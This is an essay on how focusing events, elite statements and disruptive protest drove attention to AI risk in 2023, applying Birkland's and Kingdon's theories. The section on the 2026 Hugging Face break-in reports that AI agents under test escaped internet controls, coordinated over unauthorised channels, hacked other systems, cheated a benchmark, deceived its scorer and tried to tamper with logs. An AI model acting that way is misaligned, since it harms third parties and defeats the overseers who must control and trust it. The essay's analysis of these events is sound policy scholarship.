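# Focusing events, elite statements and disruption as drivers of attention to AI risk

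## The rise in attention to AI risk in 2023

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, ranging from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction after people lose control of AI systems. The subject received little public attention in 2022. By the end of 2023, a US Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on how to regulate AI, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a warning about extinction, and 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a declaration about the dangers of the most capable systems.

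Political scientists have long asked why an issue suddenly gains attention, and several explanations could apply to AI risk in 2023. One is the focusing event, Thomas Birkland's term for a sudden event that does or reveals harm. Another is the elite statement, a public declaration by people whose position or expertise makes it news. A third is disruption, such as a blockade or an interrupted meeting. The record of 2023 contains a good deal of evidence of focusing events and elite statements, at least if they are defined loosely, and very little of disruption.

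### The events in order

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT free of charge, an event that Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, treats as the moment generative AI became a mainstream phenomenon.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. The company claimed human-level results on various professional and academic tests, in an announcement that Willison (2023) quoted the same day, while Fortune (2023) reported its warning that people should take "great care" in using the system.
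- 22 March 2023: This is the date on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter in which the nonprofit asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.
- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, announced in a newspaper interview that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, as Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*.
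- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), has the chair describing the session as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI".
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement in which Hinton, Altman and others said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war.
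- 1–2 November 2023: The British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants wrote of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

The pause letter is dated 22 March, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported it on 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says that Bengio, the institute's founder, co-signed it that day. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) partly explains the gap, reporting that someone shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo and that pranksters added false names before the institute was ready to publish it widely. The end of March is therefore the safer starting point for measuring any effect on the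 public. Counting from 22 March would credit the letter with a week of coverage that GPT-4, released on 14 March, could explain by itself.

Press coverage of AI was also rising before the letter, which is evidence against the idea that statements by famous people first drew journalists to the subject. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that online coverage of the chatbot picked up in January and February 2023, around the time that Microsoft put a ChatGPT-powered chatbot into its search engine and Google announced a rival. Television stations began running near-daily stories on chatbots at about the same time. This coverage was mostly about products, though, and a story about a new search engine draws attention to AI but not necessarily to AI risk.

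The product releases also contributed to the warnings. The Future of Life Institute defined its proposed pause by reference to GPT-4. According to Prakash, Hinton said in March that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. If the releases helped cause the warnings, the timing of events can't show how much each contributed to the rise in attention. Some of the apparent effect of a famous scientist's warning may be the delayed effect of a software release, passed on by someone reporters were ready to quote.

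Two senators at the May hearing each offered a version of one of these explanations. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic chair, told Altman that the senators had wanted him there because of his work in calling attention to the pitfalls of AI. Opening remarks are as much courtesy as evidence about causes, and both men could be right. The technology may explain why the hearing took place, and elite statements may explain who was invited to testify.

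### Salience and the three agendas

The salience of AI risk rose in 2023. Salience is how much attention or priority an issue gets, as distinct from what people believe about it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans said they believed that AI threatens humanity's future. If a second pollster asked one of those people the next day to name the most important problem facing the country, she could answer the price of food without contradicting herself or having changed her mind about AI. She could agree that AI is a threat and say the same of nuclear weapons, pandemics and a dozen other dangers, but she could name only one problem as the most important.

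The signatories asked for AI risk to be made a priority, and the Center for AI Safety's press release offered the poll as a sign that the public felt the same way. But the poll only measured belief, and 61 percent of people could hold that belief even if hardly anyone considered AI a more pressing concern than their rent.

Researchers who study salience usually speak of agendas, meaning the limited set of issues that a group attends to at a given time. Three agendas are relevant here, and an issue can rise on one without rising on the others.

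The media agenda is the set of issues that news outlets cover. Researchers measure it by counting stories or minutes of airtime, and the results depend on the search term they choose. Pedersen searched the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* and *The Economist* for the word "ChatGPT" up to 20 May 2023, kept the 55 articles that touched on education, and sorted them by theme. Vulnerability, fear or existential risk came up in 19 of them. Counting every article with "ChatGPT" in it would therefore have included many stories about homework and office software. Counting only articles that contain "existential risk" would miss coverage of other risks people see in AI, such as losing their jobs.

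The public agenda is the set of issues that ordinary people rank as important. The standard measure is the "most important problem" question, in which pollsters ask people to name the biggest problem facing the country without giving them a list. Because each respondent can give only one or two answers, an issue can worry millions of people and still register at around one percent. Search data are more sensitive, and anyone can follow them day by day. But they measure curiosity, so a student looking for a chatbot to write an essay adds as much to the total for "AI" as someone worried by Hinton's interview.

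The policy agenda is the set of issues that governments work on, and researchers measure it by counting hearings, bills and official documents. Such a count would record the session of 16 May as one Senate hearing on artificial intelligence, but a researcher would have to read the transcript to learn whether senators were attending to extinction. In his opening statement, Blumenthal called the loss of huge numbers of jobs perhaps "the biggest nightmare", and the harms he listed as already visible included disinformation, housing discrimination and voice cloning. Hawley came closer to the fear of extinction when he wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. The Bletchley Declaration is easier to classify because the governments wrote directly about catastrophic harm, although they also discussed privacy, bias and economic growth.

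The media and public agendas were already moving at different speeds in the spring of 2023. Story counts had risen steeply, and television had been running chatbot stories almost daily for months. Yet when Fox News polled American voters in April, about half said they were not very familiar, or not at all familiar, with AI programs like ChatGPT, according to the Columbia Journalism Review piece. Anyone who claims that "attention" rose in 2023 should therefore specify whose attention they mean.

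### Protest, and what disruption could have added

Protesters came late to the rise in attention. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, according to the group's *About Us* page. The group describes a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as its first public action. Its notice for the event scheduled an hour and a quarter around midday on 23 May (PauseAI, 2023). However, PauseAI's list of past protests begins with one outside Google DeepMind in London on 19 May. The list has 14 entries by the time of the Bletchley summit, two of which the group marks as not officially its own.

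The protests drew small crowds. One attendee estimated that 30 to 40 people came to the October protest, which a supporter had announced as the largest ever held on AI safety.

These protests were also orderly. PauseAI rejects civil disobedience that breaks the law, and Stop AI, which takes the opposite view, formed only in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Stop AI's two founders had both been involved in PauseAI before a quarrel over this point. The rise in attention in 2023 therefore came with almost no disruption, although PauseAI's list covers only its own protests and may miss disruptions by others.

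Disruption here means nonviolent action that deliberately interrupts normal activity, such as blocking an entrance, occupying an office or stopping a meeting. A lawful march does not count, nor does standing outside Microsoft with a placard. Disruption usually involves breaking the law, but not always. Radical action is a wider term that covers disruption and other nonviolent tactics outside ordinary campaigning. The clearest example of these other tactics is the hunger strike, which need not interrupt anyone's activity. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, later staged one outside the headquarters of the AI company Anthropic.

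What disruption adds is a question about its marginal contribution, meaning the attention an issue gets with an action minus what it would have got without it, all else equal. Written out, with *A* for attention on whichever agenda is in question:

marginal contribution = *A*(with the action) − *A*(without the action)

Suppose that activists block the doors of an AI company in the week it launches a new model, and that newspapers run 40 stories on AI risk that week. The blockade's contribution is the difference between 40 and the number of stories that would have run without it. If the launch alone would have produced 38, the blockade added two. If the launch alone would have produced 45, because editors had planned pieces about the model's dangers but ran pieces about the arrests instead, the blockade reduced the total by five. Researchers can't observe the same week without the blockade,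 so they have to estimate that number from comparable weeks, other issues or experiments.

Attention to AI risk rose in 2023 without disruption, so disruption was not necessary for the rise. Lawful protest does not explain how the rise began either, because the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the Senate hearing all came before the first entry on PauseAI's list. Protest could have contributed to what came later. In its Brussels notice, PauseAI asked governments to organise a summit on the risks of AI, and the British government held one less than six months later. But this is weak evidence that the protest had an effect, because Altman, Hinton and the leaders of the major laboratories had also issued public warnings in the meantime.

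Attention to AI risk rose a great deal in 2023 with almost no disruption, but this does not show that disruption is useless. To know what a blockade would have added that year, one would need to compare attention with a blockade to attention without one, and only attention without one was observed.

A firm answer for 2023 also would not carry over to other years. In May alone, reporters could cover a famous resignation, a Senate hearing and an extinction warning signed by the people building the technology, so they had little need for a disruptive protest, such as someone locking a door. In a month without such events, the same protest might be the only reason for a newspaper to mention AI risk, or it might go unreported because no editor was thinking about the subject.

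## What counts as a focusing event, and which AI events qualify

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He had interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy in the United States to learn why some issues reach the government's agenda while others wait for years. In his multiple streams framework, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. When they come together, a policy window opens, a short period in which officials are unusually ready to act on an issue.

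Statistics can open a policy window, for example when unemployment climbs. But Kingdon thought that officials often overlook the numbers unless something else draws attention to the problem, such as a crisis, a disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, a medical imaging machine. People already sensed that medicine was getting expensive, and the scanner came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine.

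All three kinds are easy to imagine for AI. A system that malfunctioned and shut down a hospital would cause a crisis. A sentence that puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war could become a symbol. A senator who asked a chatbot for a speech and could not tell the result from her own writing would have had the relevant personal experience. But a definition this wide covers nearly everything that could have raised attention in 2023, including the warnings from famous people that researchers would want to compare with events.

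### Birkland's narrower definition

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposed keeping crises and disasters and dropping the other two kinds. A disaster happens at a particular time and place, he argued, whereas advocates are making and spreading symbols all the time, and a policymaker's experience mostly explains why that one person takes up a cause. The paper is a conference draft that he marked as work in progress, but its definition goes back to his 1997 book *After Disaster*. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper of which Birkland is a co-author, quote that definition in full. It has four parts:

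- **The event is sudden and relatively rare.** An earthquake comes without warning and a hurricane with only a few days' notice. Specialists may have expected something of the sort for years. In Birkland's 2019 version, what matters is that elected officials, general reporters and the public did not expect it there and then.
- **It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm.** Deaths and wrecked property make this obvious in most cases, but an accident that narrowly misses doing great damage can also qualify.
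- **The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest.** Kingdon compared plane crashes with car crashes. Flying is safer, but one plane crash kills many people in one place, so aviation produces more focusing events.
- **Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.** Officials who hear of a problem weeks early can prepare their response or play the problem down before anyone else has heard of it.

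Birkland called an event that meets these criteria a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know how much attention it will draw until it has happened. He looked for effects over the following two years. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers called an event "focusing" only after it had drawn attention, the claim that focusing events draw attention would be true by definition. With the criteria fixed beforehand, an event can meet all of them and still change nothing, and DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters do little to mobilise people.

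Other theories of policymaking use broader terms, and some count court rulings, recessions or shifts in public opinion as shocks that can change an agenda. Birkland's definition is narrower, but it relies on things a researcher can measure, such as the number of deaths, the cost of the damage or the population of the affected area.

### Oil spills and nuclear accidents

Birkland tested his theory on natural disasters and industrial accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examines whether such events change the issues that dominate an agenda, and how interest groups respond. His earlier *After Disaster* compared which groups appeared before US congressional committees, and whether they named particular oil spills. If an event has moved the agenda, the witnesses at later hearings and the subjects they discuss should change.

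In most cases, the dominant issues changed after an event. Events could also mobilise interest groups, which then often tried to widen or contain the debate. But the pattern varied with the kind of event and with who was already active in the field. Hurricanes have no lobby, but oil companies and nuclear utilities have a great deal to lose from new regulation, and their representatives can dispute at hearings what an accident means.

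The nuclear industry was much readier to testify about its worst accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, than the oil industry was about its own, the 1989 spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* on the Alaskan coast. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups testified more often than before and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they spoke of oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the *Exxon Valdez*.

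Birkland gives two reasons for the difference. One is that people could see the damage from the spill. It left oil on birds, sea mammals and beaches in a place that many Americans thought of as pristine wilderness, and television showed the pictures nationwide. The accident at Three Mile Island did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. Supporters of nuclear power could therefore describe it as a success for "defense in depth", meaning layers of backup systems, while the pictures of oiled animals made a similar claim hard for the oil industry to make.

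The other reason is what had happened in each field beforehand. According to DeLeo and colleagues, Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spill legislation, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Nuclear power was already in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that Congress's cosy arrangements for promoting the industry had collapsed by 1974 and that civilian nuclear power was hardly viable by then. If they are right, much of the industry's decline would have happened without the accident, so the accident contributed less than many people believe.

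This evidence has limits. Committees choose whom to invite, so a change in the witness list reflects committee chairs' decisions as well as interest groups' efforts. Birkland concedes that he measured how much the agenda grew and paid little attention to what people were saying. Researchers in this field also tend to study disaster-prone subjects, which may make events look more important to policy in general than they are.

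### What Birkland changed in 2019

Birkland originally assumed that a disaster clarifies a problem because officials investigate and learn what went wrong and how to prevent it. By 2019 he considered this account mechanistic and at best incomplete. An event may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not guarantee policy change, and people may disagree more about the problem afterward than before.

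The attacks of 11 September 2001 are his main example. The hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got through unlocked cockpit doors, and Congress acted on both problems. The attacks also revived a wide range of older proposals on aviation security. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, which included many provisions that conservatives had wanted for years, well before any commission had studied the causes. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, music, parents and school funding. Congress passed harsher penalties and more money for school security, which were among the few measures it could realistically enact.

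Birkland concluded that a large event becomes a symbol over time. This differs from Kingdon's wider definition because the event comes first and supplies the symbol. Advocates then give the symbol whatever meaning suits their policy. The number of proposed solutions grows quickly after an event, then shrinks as people learn which are unconstitutional or politically hopeless.

It also shrinks because attention fades. Anthony Downs described this in 1972 as the issue-attention cycle. The public makes an "alarmed discovery" of a problem, concern rises suddenly, and interest then declines as people realize what a solution would cost. Groups that want change therefore have to act fast, while their opponents can wait. Birkland is more hopeful than Downs that some effects may outlast the attention. For example, the Oil Pollution Act stayed in force after television crews had left Alaska.

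In the 2019 paper, Birkland writes that a focusing event, as scholars mainly use the term, is outside the control of the major actors, who cannot gain an advantage by planning it in advance. He gives a protest rally as an example of something they can plan. A blockade is also planned, so it is not a focusing event in this sense. Blockades may still draw attention, but research on how earthquakes and oil spills shift agendas is not evidence about how blockades do so.

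The exclusion applies to both sides. AI companies are major actors in AI policy, so a product launch on a date the company chose is also a planned event.

### An agenda can change without a focusing event

DeLeo and colleagues found that the COVID-19 pandemic met only some of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event, although commentators and scholars had called it one from early on. It was harmful and relatively rare, but it spread across the whole world instead of striking one place. They also judged that it was not sudden for US policymakers, since Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019 and the United States confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020. Officials and the public did not learn of it at the same time either. American health agencies were already responding in the first week of January, but widespread news coverage began only in February and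 March.

Yet the pandemic dominated both the media and policy agendas. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in *The New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, which transcribes what members say on the floor, for 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They then used a regression to relate those counts to case numbers for COVID-19, SARS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza. A one-standard-deviation increase in COVID-19 cases, or about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 percent more stories in the *Times*.

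Those percentages are probably too low. The researchers seem to have taken them directly from the regression coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394, but this type of model (negative binomial) normally uses a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the coefficients mean that entries in the *Record* roughly doubled (*e*^0.706 ≈ 2.0) and stories in the *Times* increased about thirtyfold (*e*^3.394 ≈ 30). Both sets of figures are rough because they rest on only nine months of the pandemic, but either way COVID-19 dominated both agendas. Congress passed 11 laws in response between March and August 2020.

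DeLeo and colleagues proposed treating sudden events and slowly worsening statistics as two ends of a continuum. When cases pile up fast enough, people stop reacting to each new figure and start treating them all as a single event. A crisis that lasts for months can also open several policy windows, whereas an earthquake might open one. Although some exclude the pandemic from the definition, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a prime example of a massive global focusing event.

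The disagreement is partly about what "focusing event" means. Whichever side is right, a subject can dominate the news and the legislature without a sudden, local disaster. So even if nothing in 2023 met Birkland's criteria, the rise in attention to AI that year would not contradict the theory.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event in July 2026 comes much closer to qualifying as a focusing event. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, when the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed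 the incident mainly to a research model it had never released.

The models were running as agents, which could take long series of actions on their own. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) gave the number of agents as about 1,200 and the dates as 7 to 13 July.

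Accounts of the agents' goal changed over the summer. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. According to Greenblatt's August summary, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then worked for days on tricking the scoring program into accepting their cheats, even trying to tamper with logs. The agents were not trying to hurt Hugging Face in either account.

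The public learned the story in instalments. OpenAI published a statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and released a 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood published their 91 pages. According to the talk, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they had already been cancelled, a detail Willison found striking in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

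Set against Birkland's criteria, the break-in does fairly well, with some doubt about three of them.

Whether an event counts as sudden depends on who has to be surprised by it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. An event that one company could have seen coming may still be sudden for senators and reporters, who had no access to its test logs, and that is enough under Birkland's 2019 wording.

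Rarity is harder to judge. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Misbehaving agents are therefore common, but a break-in at another company by hundreds of agents working together is much less common. Such cases might lose their effect if they became routine, since Birkland suspects that frequent events stop being focusing events. Before that point, repetition can add to their effect, because, as Kingdon observed, one accident may look like a fluke but two close together suggest a trend.

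The criterion of simultaneous discovery concerns officials and the public, so the break-in can meet it even though OpenAI knew first. It does if officials learned of the break-in from the same announcements as everyone else. But OpenAI controlled much of what anyone could find out, whereas reporters can inspect the beaches themselves after a tanker spill. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the months when the behaviour was taking shape.

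The harm and the victim in the Hugging Face attack are clear enough. The company and its users are identifiable, and one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. For a near miss, possible future harm counts for more than actual damage.

Still, the break-in looks more like Three Mile Island than the *Exxon Valdez*. It left nothing to photograph, and most people would need a long explanation to see why it was alarming. Birkland's study suggests that this would make it easier for the industry to dispute what the incident meant. But OpenAI did not do this the way the nuclear industry had. It concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security. The company's critics could therefore quote its own report, much as environmental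 groups used the spill.

Government responses and protest sign-ups after the incident are early evidence of an effect. Birkland's two-year period for observing effects runs until July 2028, so as of October 2026 the break-in is still only a potential focusing event.

### The criteria applied to five AI events

The table compares the break-in with three events from 2022 and 2023 and with a blockade of an AI company's offices. The last column shows whether each event meets Birkland's later condition that contestants must not have planned it.

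| Event | Sudden and rare? | Does or reveals harm? | Definable place or group? | Officials and public learn together? | Unplanned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Yes, for the public | Partly: it showed abilities that people could misuse | Arguably: students, teachers, writers | Yes | No |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Partly | No: it argued that harm was possible | No: society as a whole | Yes | No |
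| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Partly | No: it asserted a risk | No: humanity | Yes | No |
| Blockade | For its target, yes | Not harm from AI: it delays staff and visitors | Yes | Only if reporters cover it | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The pause letter and the extinction statement are the easiest to rule out. Both were written to draw attention, and the people who published them chose the timing. They also disclosed no new accident or secret test result, only the signatories' judgement about the future. By contrast, if an engineer announced that her company had concealed a break-in, the public would learn of an actual harm, and the break-in might qualify even though her announcement would not.

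A blockade fails to qualify as a focusing event for a different reason. It is sudden for the people who arrive at a locked door, and it happens in a definite place, but activists planned it, and any harm is limited to disrupting people's schedules. People who read about it learn that others are worried about AI. That may make them worry too, but they haven't seen AI do anything.

### Whether ChatGPT's release counts

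ChatGPT's release is hard to classify, but scholars do call it a focusing event. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) say that the launch and the rapid spread of generative AI together acted as a focusing event. They use Kingdon's multiple streams framework to study how large technology companies gain power over policy, and they argue that the event sped up the concentration of power in those companies. They propose adding a technology stream to Kingdon's three, with the big firms at its centre. In 2024, a Singapore research school listed the paper under a subtitle that identified generative AI itself as the focusing event.

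*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) cites Birkland when it treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event. But it also describes the launch as a carefully staged spectacle, designed to attract attention and invite millions of people to take part, which is hard to square with Birkland's exclusion of planned events. That description may be exaggerated, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT at the time as a research preview, but the launch was still planned in the sense that OpenAI chose the date.

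Birkland's 2019 paper raises a second objection that applies here. Two policy scholars, Tanya Heikkila and Paul Cairney, count major scientific breakthroughs and technological changes as events. Birkland replies that such changes may seem sudden but tend to build up over time. ChatGPT fits that description, because it was built on a type of model that OpenAI had been developing for years. Coverage also took time to build. A review of nearly 294,000 mainstream articles on generative AI by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found a first peak in January 2023, more than a month after ChatGPT's release, and another in May.

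But the launch of ChatGPT clearly drew attention. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets about it from 1.6 million users in 117 countries, covering 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. People in technical jobs tended to join the discussion early and be positive, while people whose work centred on writing tended to join later and be more sceptical. The conversation grew more critical over those two months, which the researchers attribute mainly to newcomers, not to early enthusiasts changing their minds.

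That result also shows how a launch differs from a disaster. After an oil spill, nearly all the attention is on a harm. Many of the first people to tweet about ChatGPT were pleased with it, so their tweets, like much of the early news coverage, were more about a product than a risk. Khanal and colleagues don't need to separate these two kinds of attention, since companies could gain influence from either.

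The looser definition may therefore suit their question, but it causes two problems when the question is what raised attention to AI risk. First, it would extend findings about disasters to a different kind of event. Birkland's witnesses were reacting to spills and accidents, and his results give no reason to expect a product launch to have the same effect on hearings, or that effect to fade at the same speed. Any estimate of ChatGPT's influence has to come from the record of 2023.

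The other problem is that Kingdon's definition makes it harder to compare events, elite statements and disruption. The strict definition keeps them separate, so a researcher can ask how much attention a blockade adds in the month after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. On Kingdon's definition, the extinction statement could count as a focusing event because it became a powerful symbol, and so could a blockade if a photograph of it spread widely. An activist who used this definition to argue that focusing events matter more than protest would be comparing successful protests with unsuccessful ones.

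## How elite statements draw attention

Unlike an oil spill, the pause letter and the extinction statement revealed no new harm. Most people heard of them from journalists, who had decided that the signatories were worth quoting. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett has a theory of how journalists choose whom to quote, and John Zaller has a theory of how the public responds. Both theories were published around 1990 and mainly concerned wars and party politics, so applying them to AI takes some care.

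### Whom journalists quote

Bennett (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, proposed that leading American news organisations "index" their coverage to mainstream government debate. While officials disagree about a policy, reporters also quote outsiders who share one of the official views, but they stop quoting them once the disagreement ends, even if the outsiders' arguments are still as good.

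Bennett once challenged the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw because the network had virtually dropped El Salvador from its daily news after 1984, when Congress settled on supporting a new president there. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

To test the idea, Bennett studied how *The New York Times* covered American funding for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, from January 1983 to October 1986. Two coders read summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials and recorded who expressed an opinion. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from US government sources and 139 came from domestic sources outside government, many of them presidential candidates. In 1986, opposition in the House of Representatives collapsed after a campaign that portrayed vulnerable members as soft on communism. Critics outside government then almost disappeared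 from the paper, although polls showed that a strong majority agreed with them.

Bennett studied one newspaper's coverage of one foreign policy dispute, and he expected journalists to quote a wider range of people on subjects such as civil liberties. His theory is also about officials, and neither Hinton nor Altman held public office. Bennett said that journalists look to whoever is likely to influence the outcome, which arguably describes the head of a company deciding whether to train a larger model, but he did not test that extension with his data. The theory fit better during May 2023, when Altman testified to the Senate and met President Biden.

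Bennett also observed that people outside the official debate usually get into the news through civil disobedience, protests or lawless acts, which put them in a negative light. A professor who signs an open letter may appear in the newspaper as an AI expert, but if she locks herself to a company's door, she is more likely to appear as someone the police arrested.

### What the public does with a warning

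Zaller set out his Receive-Accept-Sample model in a 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A university handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, reproduces its four axioms, which in plainer words are:

- **Reception.** The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely she is to come across messages about it and understand them.
- **Resistance.** People tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
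- **Accessibility.** The more recently a person has thought about something, the faster it comes to mind.
- **Response.** People answer survey questions by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind at that moment.

The last axiom reflects an assumption in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) that most people are internally conflicted over most political issues and have no ready-made opinion as specific as a pollster's question.

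An elite cue is a signal from a prominent person that others use as a shortcut for deciding what to think or what deserves attention. For example, "AI could kill everyone" is a cue about what to think, while "Governments should take AI as seriously as nuclear war" is mainly a cue about what deserves attention. Zaller, who was mostly concerned with what people think, argued that citizens facing a confusing number of issues often adopt the positions of political figures they trust.

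Zaller's axioms nevertheless imply that attention can rise without any change in belief. A reader has to receive and accept a message to change her mind, but she only has to receive it to think about the subject. Someone who reads Hinton's warning and decides he is wrong has still thought about extinction, and if a pollster calls that evening, AI will come to mind faster than it would have the day before. The effect should fade unless something reminds her. This is an inference from Zaller's model, which he built to explain opinions on policy.

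Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defended the core of the model but conceded that he had overstated how much elites shape opinion. He noted that politicians often say what they think voters already want to hear. He also cited Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote.

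The Center for AI Safety presented its extinction statement as affirming "growing public sentiment". If some signatories spoke up because the public was already worried, part of the attention that followed would have come without their signatures. And if Lenz's finding holds for AI, people could repeat a famous scientist's warning to a pollster and then vote on other issues.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement as cues

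In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause for six months and to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

On 29 March, the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI (Kahn, 2023). The total eventually reached 31,810. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the other signatories first learned of it when asked to sign.

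*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) collected the views of 37 early signatories of the pause letter through interviews and questionnaires. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly worried about extinction, but they shared a belief that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, some wanted to hurry regulators, and some wanted the public to pay attention. The study was coursework by two MIT students and was not peer reviewed, and people who agree to be interviewed may not be typical. But if the findings are roughly right, signing the letter was better evidence of what someone wanted others to notice than of what they believed.

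The extinction statement was 22 words long and proposed no policy. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explained why to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He wanted to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or remedies, and thought a list of 30 interventions would dilute the message. CNN (2023) reported that David Krueger, an AI professor at Cambridge, had first proposed the statement. The organisers showed it to a few well-known experts, and from there it reached the major laboratories.

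The more than 350 signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whereas few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter. Professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed. *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (Zahn, 2023) lists the musician Grimes and the environmental activist Bill McKibben as signatories too. Meta's leaders did not sign, and at first neither did Yann LeCun, who led its AI research and had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

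The sentence was broad enough for all these people to sign. Altman could sign it without promising to delay any model, which would have been hard with the pause letter. A signatory could have in mind an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, and could put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred or one in two. The list of names therefore reveals little about what any of them believed, beyond the view that the risk deserved priority. But the sentence was a very direct cue about what deserved attention. Zaller's resistance axiom may also have worked in its favour, since readers would have had trouble attaching a party label to a list that included both McKibben and the chief executive of OpenAI.

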